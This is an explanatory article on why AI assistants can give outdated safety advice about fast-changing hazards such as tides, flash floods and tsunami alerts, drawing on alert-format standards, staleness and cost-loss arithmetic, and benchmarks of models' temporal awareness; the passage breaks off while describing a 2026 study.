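# How AI assistants should answer safety questions when hazards change faster than their knowledge

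## How an assistant comes to give old safety advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of earlier writing. People ask these assistants whether a trail is passable, a road is open or a country is safe to visit. Many such questions concern a time-varying hazard, a danger whose level changes within minutes, hours, days or a season. The assistant's information about the hazard may be stale, meaning that it was true when recorded but is no longer true when the assistant uses it.

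A user might ask an assistant, "Is it safe to walk out to the tidal island this afternoon?" A tidal island is joined to the mainland at low water by a causeway or a stretch of sand, which the sea covers as the tide rises. (One example is Sully Island, off south Wales, which also appears in the incident reports.) Part of a good answer never changes. Tides cut people off, the water can fill low ground behind a walker before it reaches the walker's feet, and nobody should start across late. A model could learn all of that from a 1990 guidebook and be right. The rest of the answer depends on when low water falls that day, whether wind or low air pressure is holding the sea above its predicted level, and whether any authority has issued an alert for that coast.

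Information about the day's conditions goes out of date quickly. On most coasts, high and low tide come roughly 50 minutes later each day, so after a week a low-tide time is wrong by nearly six hours, which is about the gap between low and high tide. A walker who set out at last week's low-tide time would reach the causeway near high tide. An assistant's answer giving that time would look exactly like a correct one.

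### Four places where the information can be old

An assistant's oldest information comes from its model's training data. Developers train the model on text that contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The cutoff is usually months before the model's release, and people keep using the model long after the release.

A model's knowledge also doesn't stop cleanly at one date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models. Another model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for the dates at which the average grade fell. Grok-4's grades fell in late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff that xAI declares, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023 when the researchers asked. The gaps were wider for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose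 grades fell in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024, and which gave its cutoff as September 2021. The grades of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and it declined to answer nearly half the questions about events between those dates.

How a model handles questions about events after its cutoff probably matters more for safety than when its cutoff is. After its last drop in performance, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B about 13%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The questions were also about news, and the prompt told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know, an instruction that a person asking about a beach is unlikely to add.

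Pęzik and colleagues also give an example of a question with no hint of a date. They asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose cutoff they put at October 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, less strict American thresholds, with no sign of doubt. The same level became the European Union's biological limit in February 2024.

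A later training cutoff would help with rules of that kind, but it wouldn't help the walker, because even training data collected up to last night can't include an alert issued this afternoon.

The assistant therefore has to look up current information, and it can also give old advice because it decides not to. Most assistants can now search the web. The model writes a tool call, a structured request (for tide times at a named place, say) that the software around the model carries out. The software then adds the results to the text the model reads before it answers. The developer usually lists the available tools in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt often includes today's date as well. Without the date or access to a clock, the model cannot work out what day a user means by "this afternoon".

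In many products, the model decides whether to search. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models that can search may still fail to detect that a question depends on time. Their benchmark doesn't test this, since it measures models' knowledge and not when they search, but the failure is plausible. "This afternoon" is a strong hint that a question depends on time. "Can you walk to the island?" contains no such hint, though the person typing it may be standing on the beach. An assistant that has not searched can still offer a disclosure, a statement that it cannot see, or has not checked, current conditions, but nothing in the system requires it to.

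Even when an assistant searches, it may read a stored copy of a web page instead of fetching the page again, which saves time and money. The harm a stored copy can do depends on how quickly its information changes, as well as on its age. A tide table for the whole year, saved in January, is still good in August if the assistant reads the right line. A page of tsunami alerts saved an hour ago may already be missing an upgrade. Even on the live American tsunami site, a reader can land on an old message. The U.S. Tsunami Warning Centers' *Map FAQ* cautions that a linked message "may not be the most recent message issued for a region".

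The last source of old advice is the conversation itself. Suppose the assistant checks at ten o'clock, finds no alert for the coast and tells the user so. The authority issues an alert at half past ten. At eleven the user writes, "Great, setting off now, what should I pack?" The model works from the conversation so far, including its ten o'clock answer, and unless the software adds time stamps, nothing shows that the answer is an hour old. If the assistant replies that the coast is clear and a rain jacket will do, it has given false reassurance, which means telling a user that there is no alert or hazard while an official alert is in force. This failure can also combine with others, for example if the ten o'clock check read a stored copy from the previous night.

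### How fast different hazards change

An hour's delay makes some kinds of information dangerously out of date but hardly matters for others. In the table below, the tsunami row follows the US National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022), and the flash flood row follows the agency's August 2021 instruction on flood products. The other rows describe common practice, which varies by country.

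| Information | Who issues it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning | Tsunami warning centre | Next message normally within 30 to 60 minutes; up to 120 minutes later in a long event |
| Flash flood warning | Local office of the weather service | No schedule; valid until its stated end or a cancellation; extensions usually 6 hours or less |
| Wildfire evacuation order | Local emergency managers, police or sheriff | No schedule; changes as the fire moves |
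| Tide table | National hydrographic or ocean agency | Computed far ahead; times differ every day, and weather shifts the real water level |
| Avalanche forecast | Regional avalanche centre | Usually daily in season |
| Seasonal snow on a trail | Park or land manager | Over days to weeks, with irregular reports |
| Travel advisory | Foreign ministry | Periodic review, and at any time when events demand it |

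The first tsunami message is the most open to revision. In the first minutes, warning centres know only the earthquake's location, depth and strength, and they issue most initial alerts on that alone. Sea-level readings come later, and the centre may then raise, lower or end the alert. Each message also gives the time of the next one, which is very useful for an assistant to pass on.

Flash floods don't follow even that kind of schedule, so a page that shows no warning at noon is weak evidence that there will be none at one o'clock. A warning's stated end time can also mislead, because forecasters may extend the warning repeatedly, for 24 hours or more if the rain continues. An assistant using a stored copy could tell a driver that a warning ends at three o'clock after the forecast office has extended it to nine.

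A tsunami that starts close to shore may arrive before any official message, so the National Weather Service tells people to learn the natural warnings. In this case, advice that stays the same is more useful than live information. After a strong or long earthquake on the coast, people should go to high ground without waiting for a website to confirm the danger.

### How an official alert carries its time limits

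An official alert is a warning, watch or advisory from the authority responsible for the hazard, with a time of issue and usually a time of expiry. Many authorities publish their alerts in a shared digital format maintained by the standards body OASIS. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) sets out the format's labelled fields, which let sirens, phones, broadcasters and websites all work from one message. The National Weather Service's *NWS Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) User Training* (2023) reproduces a flood warning for part of east central Kansas. The values in that warning show what the main fields do.

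| Field | What it records | Kansas flood warning, 25 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| sent | When the issuer created the message | 10:21 |
| effective | When the information takes effect (the same as "sent" if absent) | 10:21 |
| onset | When the issuer expects the hazard to begin | 10:21 |
| expires | When the information in the message runs out | 15:30 |
| status | Whether the message is real, an exercise, a test, a draft or network traffic | Actual |
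| msgType | Message type: chiefly a new alert, an update or a cancellation | Alert |
| references | Earlier messages to which this one refers | None, as the alert is new |

In American practice, an alert's "expires" field gives the time after which the information in the message is too old to use, though it is easily mistaken for the end of the danger. The forecaster should have updated or cancelled the alert by then, unless the event is over. The expected end of the hazard goes in a separate entry, "eventEndingTime". The two times are the same for a severe thunderstorm warning but can be far apart for longer events. In a National Weather Service example, a flood watch message expired at 01:15 on 14 September 2023, while the event was expected to end at 08:00 on 17 September. An assistant that took the earlier time for an all-clear would have reassured people with more than three days of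 possible flooding still ahead. Once "expires" has passed, the assistant should fetch the next message.

The ambiguity bothered the forecasters too. Mike Gerber, a scientist at the weather service, asked the people who maintain the standard to discuss what "expires" means and to add a proper end-time field. He explained in *NWS items for CAP-SC* that his agency used "expires" for the moment when information "has gone stale".

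Some alerts have no end time. Tsunami and hurricane alerts run until further notice, and the National Weather Service's *cap documentation* says they omit "eventEndingTime". OASIS makes even "expires" optional, and if an issuer omits it, each recipient may set its own policy on when the message lapses. An assistant therefore can't calculate from a saved tsunami alert whether the alert is over. It needs a live source, meaning one that the responsible body updates as conditions change. Deferral means relying on such a source for the decisive current fact, either by quoting the source with its time or by sending the user to it.

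A message of type "Update" replaces earlier alerts, and its "references" field lists the sender, identifier and sending time of each one. A "Cancel" message identifies the alerts it cancels in the same way. In a guide to its own alerts, the National Weather Service (2017) explains that it lists every message still active in this field, not just the latest, because otherwise an old alert could stay active if one message were lost.

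These links point only from the new message to the old one. Copies of the old message, whether stored or earlier in a conversation, stay unchanged. An assistant can therefore read a genuine alert that is hours from expiring and be unable to tell from the text that a replacement went out ten minutes ago.

Alerts also end in different ways. The same National Weather Service guide reserves "Cancel" for alerts sent by mistake; when a hazard has passed, the agency sets the "urgency" field to "Past". Google's *Event changes or expiration* recommends that publishers let an alert run out at its "expires" time, with an all-clear update as the second choice and "Cancel" as the last. It also advises removing inactive alerts from a feed after about 24 to 48 hours, so a well-kept feed may contain alerts that are over. Software that treats everything in the feed as current, or that ignores the "status"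 field and passes on a test, will produce a false alarm, which is a warning of danger that is absent or does not arrive.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into an empty feed. An assistant that pulls alerts from the weather service gets new ones only when it checks. The National Weather Service's *About NWS CAP* mentions intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, which can be a long time in a tornado. The feed also leaves out some hazard information. Gerber explains in the National Weather Service's *CAP Summary* (2023) that the agency does not put its outlooks, which are early notices of possible bad weather, into the alert format because they are not alerts. An assistant can therefore use an empty feed to support the claim "There are no active alerts as of 14:05", but not the claim "There is no hazard".

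### Warning, watch and advisory

In everyday speech, "watch", "warning" and "advisory" mean nearly the same thing. In American alerts, a watch differs from a warning mainly in being less certain, and an advisory is for less severe hazards than a warning.

The National Weather Service calls its sequence of flood alerts "Ready, Set, Go". It issues an outlook when flooding may develop, typically a day or more ahead. It issues a watch when the chance of flooding has reached about 50 to 80 percent but the place or timing is still uncertain, and a warning or an advisory when flooding is happening, imminent or very likely. A user who relaxes on hearing "only a watch" has misunderstood the alert, because a flood is already more likely than not.

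The National Weather Service defines tsunami alerts partly by wave height. A warning covers coasts where the wave is, or is expected to be, more than 1 metre above the ambient sea level, and coasts where the tsunami warning centre does not yet know what to expect. An advisory covers forecast heights of 0.3 to 1 metre, with strong currents or waves that endanger people in or very near the water, but no significant flooding of the land. A watch means that a tsunami may affect the area later, and the centres normally issue it on earthquake data alone, before anyone has confirmed a destructive wave. The centre cancels any of these alerts once the height is below 0.3 metres and falling in most of the places it monitors.

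An assistant that paraphrases an alert can lose all of this. "Advisory" sounds mild, which is roughly right for someone in a house above the beach, but half a metre of fast water is dangerous for someone halfway along a causeway. It is safer to keep the issuer's word and add what it means for someone in the user's location.

Alert terms can also go out of date. After research found that its headline terms confused people, the National Weather Service decided to drop "Advisory" from its headlines and describe the hazard in plain language instead. When it explained the plan, it had set no date for the change but said it would not happen before 2025. Other countries have their own terms. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center avoids all three words in its messages to foreign governments and writes "tsunami threat" instead, so that nobody confuses its advice with the alert level each country sets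 for its own coast.

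## Theory: how fast an answer goes out of date and when checking is worth the cost

The time fields in an official alert only help an assistant that has the alert. When a user asks about a trail or a river crossing, the assistant has to judge how quickly the answer might change and whether checking again is worth the time and money. Computer scientists have recently begun to measure how answers and web pages go out of date, and weather economists worked out long ago when information about a danger is worth having.

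### How often an answer changes

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) works through a medical record in which the simplest policy, giving every stored fact the same shelf life, fails. With a shelf life of 90 days for everything, the software ranked 100-day-old blood pressure readings that were no longer useful above a 160-day-old genetic test result that was still true.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by recency, which means how soon to expect the answer to change. The classes run from "within an hour" through days, weeks, months and years to "never". The chemical symbol for gold belongs in the last class, while the name of the American president changes every few years.

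They also label each question for stationarity, meaning whether that expected rate of change stays the same across circumstances. The date of an annual conference changes once a year, so a question about it is stationary. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next Games, so a question about it is non-stationary.

Many hazards are also non-stationary, and the Guadalupe River in Texas is an extreme case. Gauge charts showed a normal flow for days before 4 July 2025, according to *The power of water that blasted through Kerr County*, a local news report by The Kerr County Lead. *Central Texas Floods* (2025), by the weather research centre CW3E, records that the river rose about 32 feet at Kerrville between 5:15 and 6:45 that morning. The National Weather Service's *Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2025)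 puts the start of minor flooding there at 5:45 and the peak at 6:45. A day-old reading would have been good enough earlier that week, but at the peak even an hour-old reading showed a river that had only just begun to flood.

Wildfires, avalanche slopes and border crossings in a tense region behave in much the same way, with long quiet periods and short violent ones. The information goes out of date fastest when the danger is rising, so a shelf life based on the average day is too long on the day that matters. (Tide times are an exception, since they change at the same steady pace all year.)

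Piryani and colleagues built a question set called RecencyQA to test whether models can judge these properties. They took some questions from three existing collections and had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write others about real-world events. They then had the same model assign each question to a recency class 13 times and used the most common answer as the label. They also polled GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether questions were stationary. If Llama's 13 answers varied, they labelled the question non-stationary regardless of the poll result. If the answers all agreed but the poll result was "non-stationary", they dropped the question. The final set has 4,031 questions, 1,121 of them non-stationary.

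The main weakness is that Llama's answers may vary because the model is uncertain, even when the rate of change doesn't depend on circumstances. Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, and their majority view matched 76% of the recency labels and 78% of the stationarity labels, so a fair number of labels are open to dispute.

The researchers then tested six openly available models, none of them among today's leading assistants. Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the exact class most often, getting 52% right when the prompt included a few examples. Its score rises to 79% if a neighbouring class also counts as correct, so its mistakes were often small.

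Gemma did much worse when circumstances changed. The researchers asked it the same non-stationary question in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but right in both less than 15% of the time. If its successes had been unrelated, that last figure would have been about 21%, so Gemma probably gave the same class in both contexts fairly often. For a river, that would mean treating the storm like any other day. Newer models may well do better.

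Even a perfect classifier would need current information to judge how long a reading will stay accurate. For a river reading, the assistant needs to know whether heavy rain is falling upstream. Outlooks and watches can help. If a flood watch is in force, the assistant should treat any river reading as short-lived, even if the reading looks harmless.

### The chance that a report is stale

A recency class doesn't say how likely it is that a particular report has already gone out of date. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, give a formula for this. They designed FreshCache, a system that saves search results and answers so that an assistant can reuse them, and it needs to estimate the risk of each reuse:

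chance of staleness = 1 − exp(−(ln 2 / h) × age)

Here h is the half-life, the time after which a stored item has a 50% chance of having changed. The chance that it is still current is 50% after one half-life, 25% after two, and 12.5% after three.

Mansoor and colleagues estimated half-lives by refetching web pages after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. Pages about timeless facts had a half-life of 22 days, because pages change even when the facts do not. The half-life was 15 hours for news and financial facts and 3 hours for fast-changing items such as prices and live scores. The researchers assumed a half-life of 30 seconds for a real-time class that includes weather and traffic, and FreshCache never reuses a stored copy for that class.

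A river report shows how the formula works. The half-lives of 6 hours in settled weather and 1 hour in a storm are only illustrative.

| Age of the report | Chance it is stale, half-life 6 hours | Chance it is stale, half-life 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 hour | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 11 hours | 0.72 | over 0.99 |

In the storm, a ten-minute-old report is as likely to be out of date as an hour-old one in settled weather. To keep that likelihood below 10%, an assistant could use a report for about 55 minutes in settled weather but only 9 minutes in the storm. The assistant needs the report's age to apply such a limit, and a model may not act on elapsed time even when it has the figures.

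The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but non-stationary hazards change at varying rates. Suppose the half-life is six hours in settled weather and one hour in a storm. If the report is six hours old and the storm began an hour ago, five-sixths of a half-life passed before the storm and a whole one has passed since, so the chance that the report is stale is 0.72. An assistant that applied the settled half-life to all six hours would get 0.50.

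A constant rate also fits scheduled information badly. If an avalanche centre publishes a forecast every morning at eight, yesterday's is still current at 7:55 but out of date at 8:05, and no smooth curve describes that sudden change. For a low-tide time, the day it applies to matters more than its age.

Mansoor and colleagues found this problem with ordinary web pages. When they fitted the half-lives to the one-hour changes and tested them after a day, 3.3% of the reused items were stale, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested on the same data. They attribute this to using a single rate, which can't capture both fast and slow changes. A small neural network that also used the website and the type of question cut the figure to 0.1%. But on one outside set of questions, 29% of the answers this version reused were wrong because they were stale.

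They also found that the pages that change fastest are the hardest to measure. Live scoreboards blocked their automated visits, so the visits recorded no changes, and the fast class at first appeared to change more slowly than the news class. Anyone who estimates half-lives for hazard pages could make the same mistake.

Many changes to a page make no difference to the answer. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model assess 396 page changes, and it judged that only 34% would have made a stored answer wrong, though the share was 67% in the real-time class. A stale hazard report can overstate the danger as well as understate it, for example if a river has fallen since a flood report. An assistant can start from the chance that a report is stale, but the user needs to know how likely it is that the danger has grown and what to do about it.

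### When to take precautions

Weather economists' cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century, gives a way to decide when checking is worth the cost. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Someone will lose L if a bad event happens and they have taken no precautions. Precautions cost C whether or not the event happens, and they prevent the whole loss. If the event has probability p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L, so precautions are worth taking when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

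In a simple case from *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss, so people should take them whenever the chance of the event is above 10%.

Real ratios are often that low or lower. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.03 for drying raisins outdoors, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. For severe weather, *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning forecast model, uses about 0.01 to 0.2. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) still applies the framework, to forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

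People who follow the rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Roulston and Smith point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that with a ratio of 0.1, as many as nine warnings in ten may be false alarms. People may stop heeding warnings that are so often wrong.

Under this rule, an assistant's "it's probably fine" can be true and still be bad advice. A 20% chance of flooding fits that phrase but is twice the threshold for someone whose ratio is 0.1. Richardson adds that nobody can choose the right threshold without knowing the user's costs and losses. The assistant usually doesn't know them, but it can ask whether the user is driving past the river or sleeping next to it. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should ask such questions when the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the bother to the user.

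### What a check is worth

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much checking is worth. Suppose some people are camping by a river. Moving to higher ground would cost them $100 in lost fees and effort, and a flood would destroy $1,000 of equipment. (We consider danger to life later.) There is a 5% chance that the authority has issued a flood warning the campers haven't seen. For simplicity, assume that a flood follows every warning and never comes without one.

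Without checking, the campers should stay, because 5% is below their threshold of 10%. Staying costs them an average of $50. With a perfect check, they would move only if there was a warning, at an average cost of 5% of $100, or $5. The check therefore saves them $45 on average and is worth making if it costs less than that.

The value of checking depends on how uncertain the campers are about what to do. At a 10% chance of a warning, where staying and moving cost the same on average, a perfect check saves $90. At 0.5% it saves only $4.50, because there is probably no warning. At 90% it saves $10, because they should move anyway.

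The half-life formula can give the probability of an unseen warning. An hour-old river report with a half-life of six hours has an 11% chance of being stale, and if half of all changes are for the worse, the chance of an unseen warning is about 5%. In the storm, the same report has a 50% chance of being stale, which raises the chance of a warning to 25%. At that probability, the campers should move unless a check shows no warning, and a perfect check saves them $75.

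Checking costs an assistant far less than any of these sums. Mansoor and colleagues found that fetching a live web page took a median of 0.9 seconds. If a search cost five cents, it would pay for itself whenever the chance of a warning the assistant hadn't seen was above about 1 in 18,000.

But searching can also make answers worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) compared models' answers with and without web search. On 500 requests from real chats to describe people, places and other things, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it searched every time. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where searching helped, as judged in hindsight. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching lowered the score in 32% of the cases where its unaided answer was good.

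Wu and colleagues conclude that a model should search only when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides. This principle is right, but their results are only weak evidence against searching for alerts, because most facts of the kind they tested don't change within the hour and their score doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. For the campers, missing a flood warning is ten times as bad as moving unnecessarily.

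Delay is sometimes the main drawback of checking, as it is after a strong earthquake on the coast. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies this with a game in which a prize sits in one of several boxes and shrinks each time the player looks inside one. The player should guess once the chance of being right exceeds the fraction of the prize that would remain after another look. If each look shrinks the prize by 5%, the player should guess only when more than 95% sure. A wrong guess only forfeits the prize, so a player who could lose more than that should be more certain before guessing.

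### Checks that miss warnings

Real checks are imperfect in two ways, which forecasters describe with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real events that the check detects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe occasions on which it signals danger. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses both to work out the average cost of following such a signal, which in the campers' terms is:

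average cost = C × (H × p + F × (1 − p)) + L × p × (1 − H)

Suppose the campers' assistant reads a stored copy of the warnings page that misses half of the warnings but never shows a false one. The average cost is then $27.50, so the check saves $22.50, half of what a perfect check would save. If the copy also showed a warning on 30% of safe occasions, perhaps because it covered the wrong county, following it would cost an average of $56, which is more than the $50 average cost of not checking.

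In settled weather, if the stored copy shows no warning, the chance that one is in force falls from 5% to 2.6%, and staying is still reasonable. In the storm, the chance falls from 25% to about 14%, which is still above the campers' threshold. They should move whatever the page shows, so the check is worth nothing to them. Relying on it would cost them $137.50 on average, compared with $100 for simply moving. A check of this quality is therefore useful in settled weather but not in the storm. These figures also don't account for the stored copy probably missing more warnings when conditions change quickly.

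Richardson found a similar pattern in real yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. People with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. People with ratios below 0.2, who have the most to lose relative to the cost of precautions, got none. Probability forecasts from the same centre were better for everyone and helped a much wider range of people. An assistant that finds a probability should therefore pass it on rather than reduce it to "safe" or "unsafe".

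Live sources can also fail. At Hunt, upstream of Kerrville, the Guadalupe peaked at 37.52 feet at 5:10 that morning. Morris's record doesn't include when the river fell there because the flood destroyed the gauge. An assistant that finds no current reading should treat that as missing information, which may be a bad sign in a storm.

### Losses without a price

The campers' example left out the chance that somebody drowns. Palmer and Richardson accept that losses can include human suffering, but using the model still requires putting a number on those losses, at least in principle.

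According to Richardson, users don't have to put a price on anything if they can say which risks they would accept. The campers could ask themselves what chance of the worst outcome would make staying seem just as bad as the certain nuisance of moving. If they say one in a thousand, that is their threshold. People who dislike risk will set a lower threshold than a calculation in money would give, and Richardson thinks most people dislike risk.

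Governments put prices on lives when they compare safety measures. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per death prevented for analyses with a base year of 2025. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, does the same for tornado warnings and also prices the time people spend sheltering. He estimates that giving people the probability of a tornado, instead of a plain warning, would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year in the United States, largely because fewer people would be killed or hurt.

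Such figures are averages over many small risks, and no camper has to accept them. But if a flood would kill one in a hundred people who stayed by the river, using such a figure adds $142,000 to a single camper's expected loss and lowers the threshold for moving from 10% to about 0.07%. A 5% chance of an unseen warning is about 70 times the new threshold.

Without a check, the camper should now leave, so checking can only save an unnecessary move. When only equipment was at stake, the camper would have stayed without a check, and checking could reveal a reason to leave. The stored copy that misses half of the warnings isn't good enough for this new purpose, because an empty result still leaves a 2.6% chance of a warning. An empty result would justify staying only if the check caught almost 99% of warnings.

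## Laboratory tests: whether models notice that time has passed

An assistant can apply a time limit to a river report only if it knows how old the report is and takes that age into account in its advice. Researchers have tested models on both abilities, mostly with invented conversations. Most recent models can work out how much time has passed when asked, but they are much worse at taking it into account without a prompt.

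### The model's cutoff and today's date

When asked for their knowledge cutoff, models often give a date earlier than the real one. The models that Pęzik and colleagues tested included 23 whose developers declare a cutoff. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date and six gave the same month. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a date nine months too early, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one 19 months too early.

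Errors in this direction would be fairly harmless if models treated everything after the stated date as unknown, but some keep answering, as GPT-OSS-120B did. Small models may be especially prone to this. Gemma 3 27B declined 46% of the questions after its last drop in performance, more than three times the 4B version's share.

Training also leaves a model with a year that it assumes is current by default. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this year in two ways. First, they prompted the model with phrases such as "In 2019 there", varying the year, and checked which verb was most likely to come next. "Was" implies that the year is past, while "is" or "will" implies that it isn't. Second, they asked the model for the current year.

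Thirteen base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, switched tense an average of about ten months from their training cutoffs. Models answered direct questions consistently only after assistant training. After it, two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, always answered 2023, their cutoff year. A model with no date in its prompt will therefore tend to treat the end of its training data as the present, even if people are using it two years later.

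Developers usually deal with this by putting the date in the system prompt. The researchers tested this approach with every year from 1900 to 2250 on a small OLMo 2 model they had trained to use such a prompt. The model gave the prompt's year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-27B always gave the year correctly, and its tenses matched for 53% of the years.

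The test is harsher than ordinary use, because most of those years are unrealistic for a real product, where the gap is usually a year or two. The small model's tenses did match when the prompt gave the year as 2029. Still, the test shows that a model can state the right date while using wording that fits a different one. A trail description, for example, might say that a bridge "will reopen" in a year that has already passed.

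### Superseded medical guidance

Medicine allows a cleaner test of whether models repeat old advice, because professional bodies publish dated guidelines and later revise them. To build TempoMed-Bench, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected such revisions and had a language model turn 721 of the changes into multiple-choice questions (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*). Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

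| Model | Current answer | Superseded answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest superseded answers, mainly because it chose "I don't know" so often. When it picked one of the two versions, it picked the old one 14% of the time, not much less than GPT-5's 18%. Declining to answer means less old advice reaches people, but it doesn't make the model much better at telling old from new.

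The knowledge cutoff doesn't fully explain these errors, because accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping sharply at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than older guidance that many papers have cited. In a smaller test, they asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at about the right year in only 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

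Letting the models search the medical literature had mixed effects. In this comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidance without tools, 85.3% with one search system and 76.6% with another. GPT-4.1 changed by about one point either way. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also found other web pages that conflicted with it.

The medical result applies best to rules and standing advice that an authority revises every few years, such as where campers may light fires or what an alert term means. It applies poorly to this afternoon's flood warning, where the main risk is that the assistant doesn't check for one. The search results also suggest that an assistant that does check could confuse a live alert with last year's news about the same river. The alert's time fields should make the two easier to tell apart than two guidelines, though TempoMed-Bench doesn't test this.

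### TicToc: when to check again

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) directly tested the decision to look again. They built TicToc, a set of conversations in which the assistant has already called a tool and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer. The assistant must either reuse that result or call the tool again.

The researchers started with 76 scenarios, several of them about outdoor hazards, and sorted them by how fast the information changes. They wrote example conversations by hand and used GPT-4o to produce more from these. GPT-4.1 and then human checkers removed poor ones, which left 1,864. Each conversation had three time-stamped versions, identical except for the gap before the user's last message.

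| Speed of change | Examples | Average short gap | Average medium gap | Average long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Baggage rules, protected-area rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Tide height, trail conditions, snow reports | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | Live weather sensors, traffic, emergency dispatch | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

The grouping captures recency but not stationarity, since a trail report counts as medium in fine weather and in a storm alike.

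At least five people then rated each of the 5,592 versions on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), with two less certain options between. The researchers kept only the 3,016 versions whose average rating was very close to 0 or 3. People favored calling the tool in 1,112 of these and answering directly in the other 1,904.

Cheng and colleagues score each model by its normalized alignment rate:

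normalized alignment rate = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

When people wanted a check, TP counts the cases where the model made one and FN the cases where it didn't. When people preferred a direct answer, TN counts the cases where the model gave one and FP the cases where it checked anyway. A model that calls the tool in 60% of the cases where people wanted a check and in 30% of the others scores ½ × (0.60 + 0.70), or 65%. A model that always checks, never checks or guesses scores 50%.

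None of the 18 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored above 65% with time stamps. Without time stamps, the best scored just over 55%. Time stamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a check. Stating the elapsed time outright, for example as "2 minutes passed", added at most four percentage points and usually nothing. Models also checked more often in conversations with more turns, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may have used the number of turns to judge how much time had passed. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 models mentioned a time stamp.

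A short reminder in the system prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt included worked examples, such as a houseplant whose soil was wet five minutes ago (no need to check) or four days ago (needs checking again). This prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but had little effect on most other models.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios, using pairs of responses in which people had preferred one and rejected the other. Scores rose sharply on the other 26 scenarios, which included tide heights and trail conditions, so the models had learned something more general than the right answer for each training scenario.

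The score has a serious weakness for safety advice because it treats a missed check and a needless one as equally bad. An assistant that always looked up the tide would score no better than one that guessed at random. The researchers also asked people to consider how much time had passed and how fast the information changes, but not how much harm a wrong answer could do. They then dropped the versions on which people were unsure, which removed nearly half of the material, probably including many of the borderline time gaps where an assistant most needs good judgement.

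### Newer models with a clock in view

Two studies from November 2026 test more recent models, and both find that models can know the time without acting on it. *Before You Continue* (2026) uses conversations in which one message sets a rule with a time limit and the user later asks a question that ignores it. In one conversation, the user may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arriving for sedation. After that cutoff, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in gulps or sips, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, recommends steady sips.

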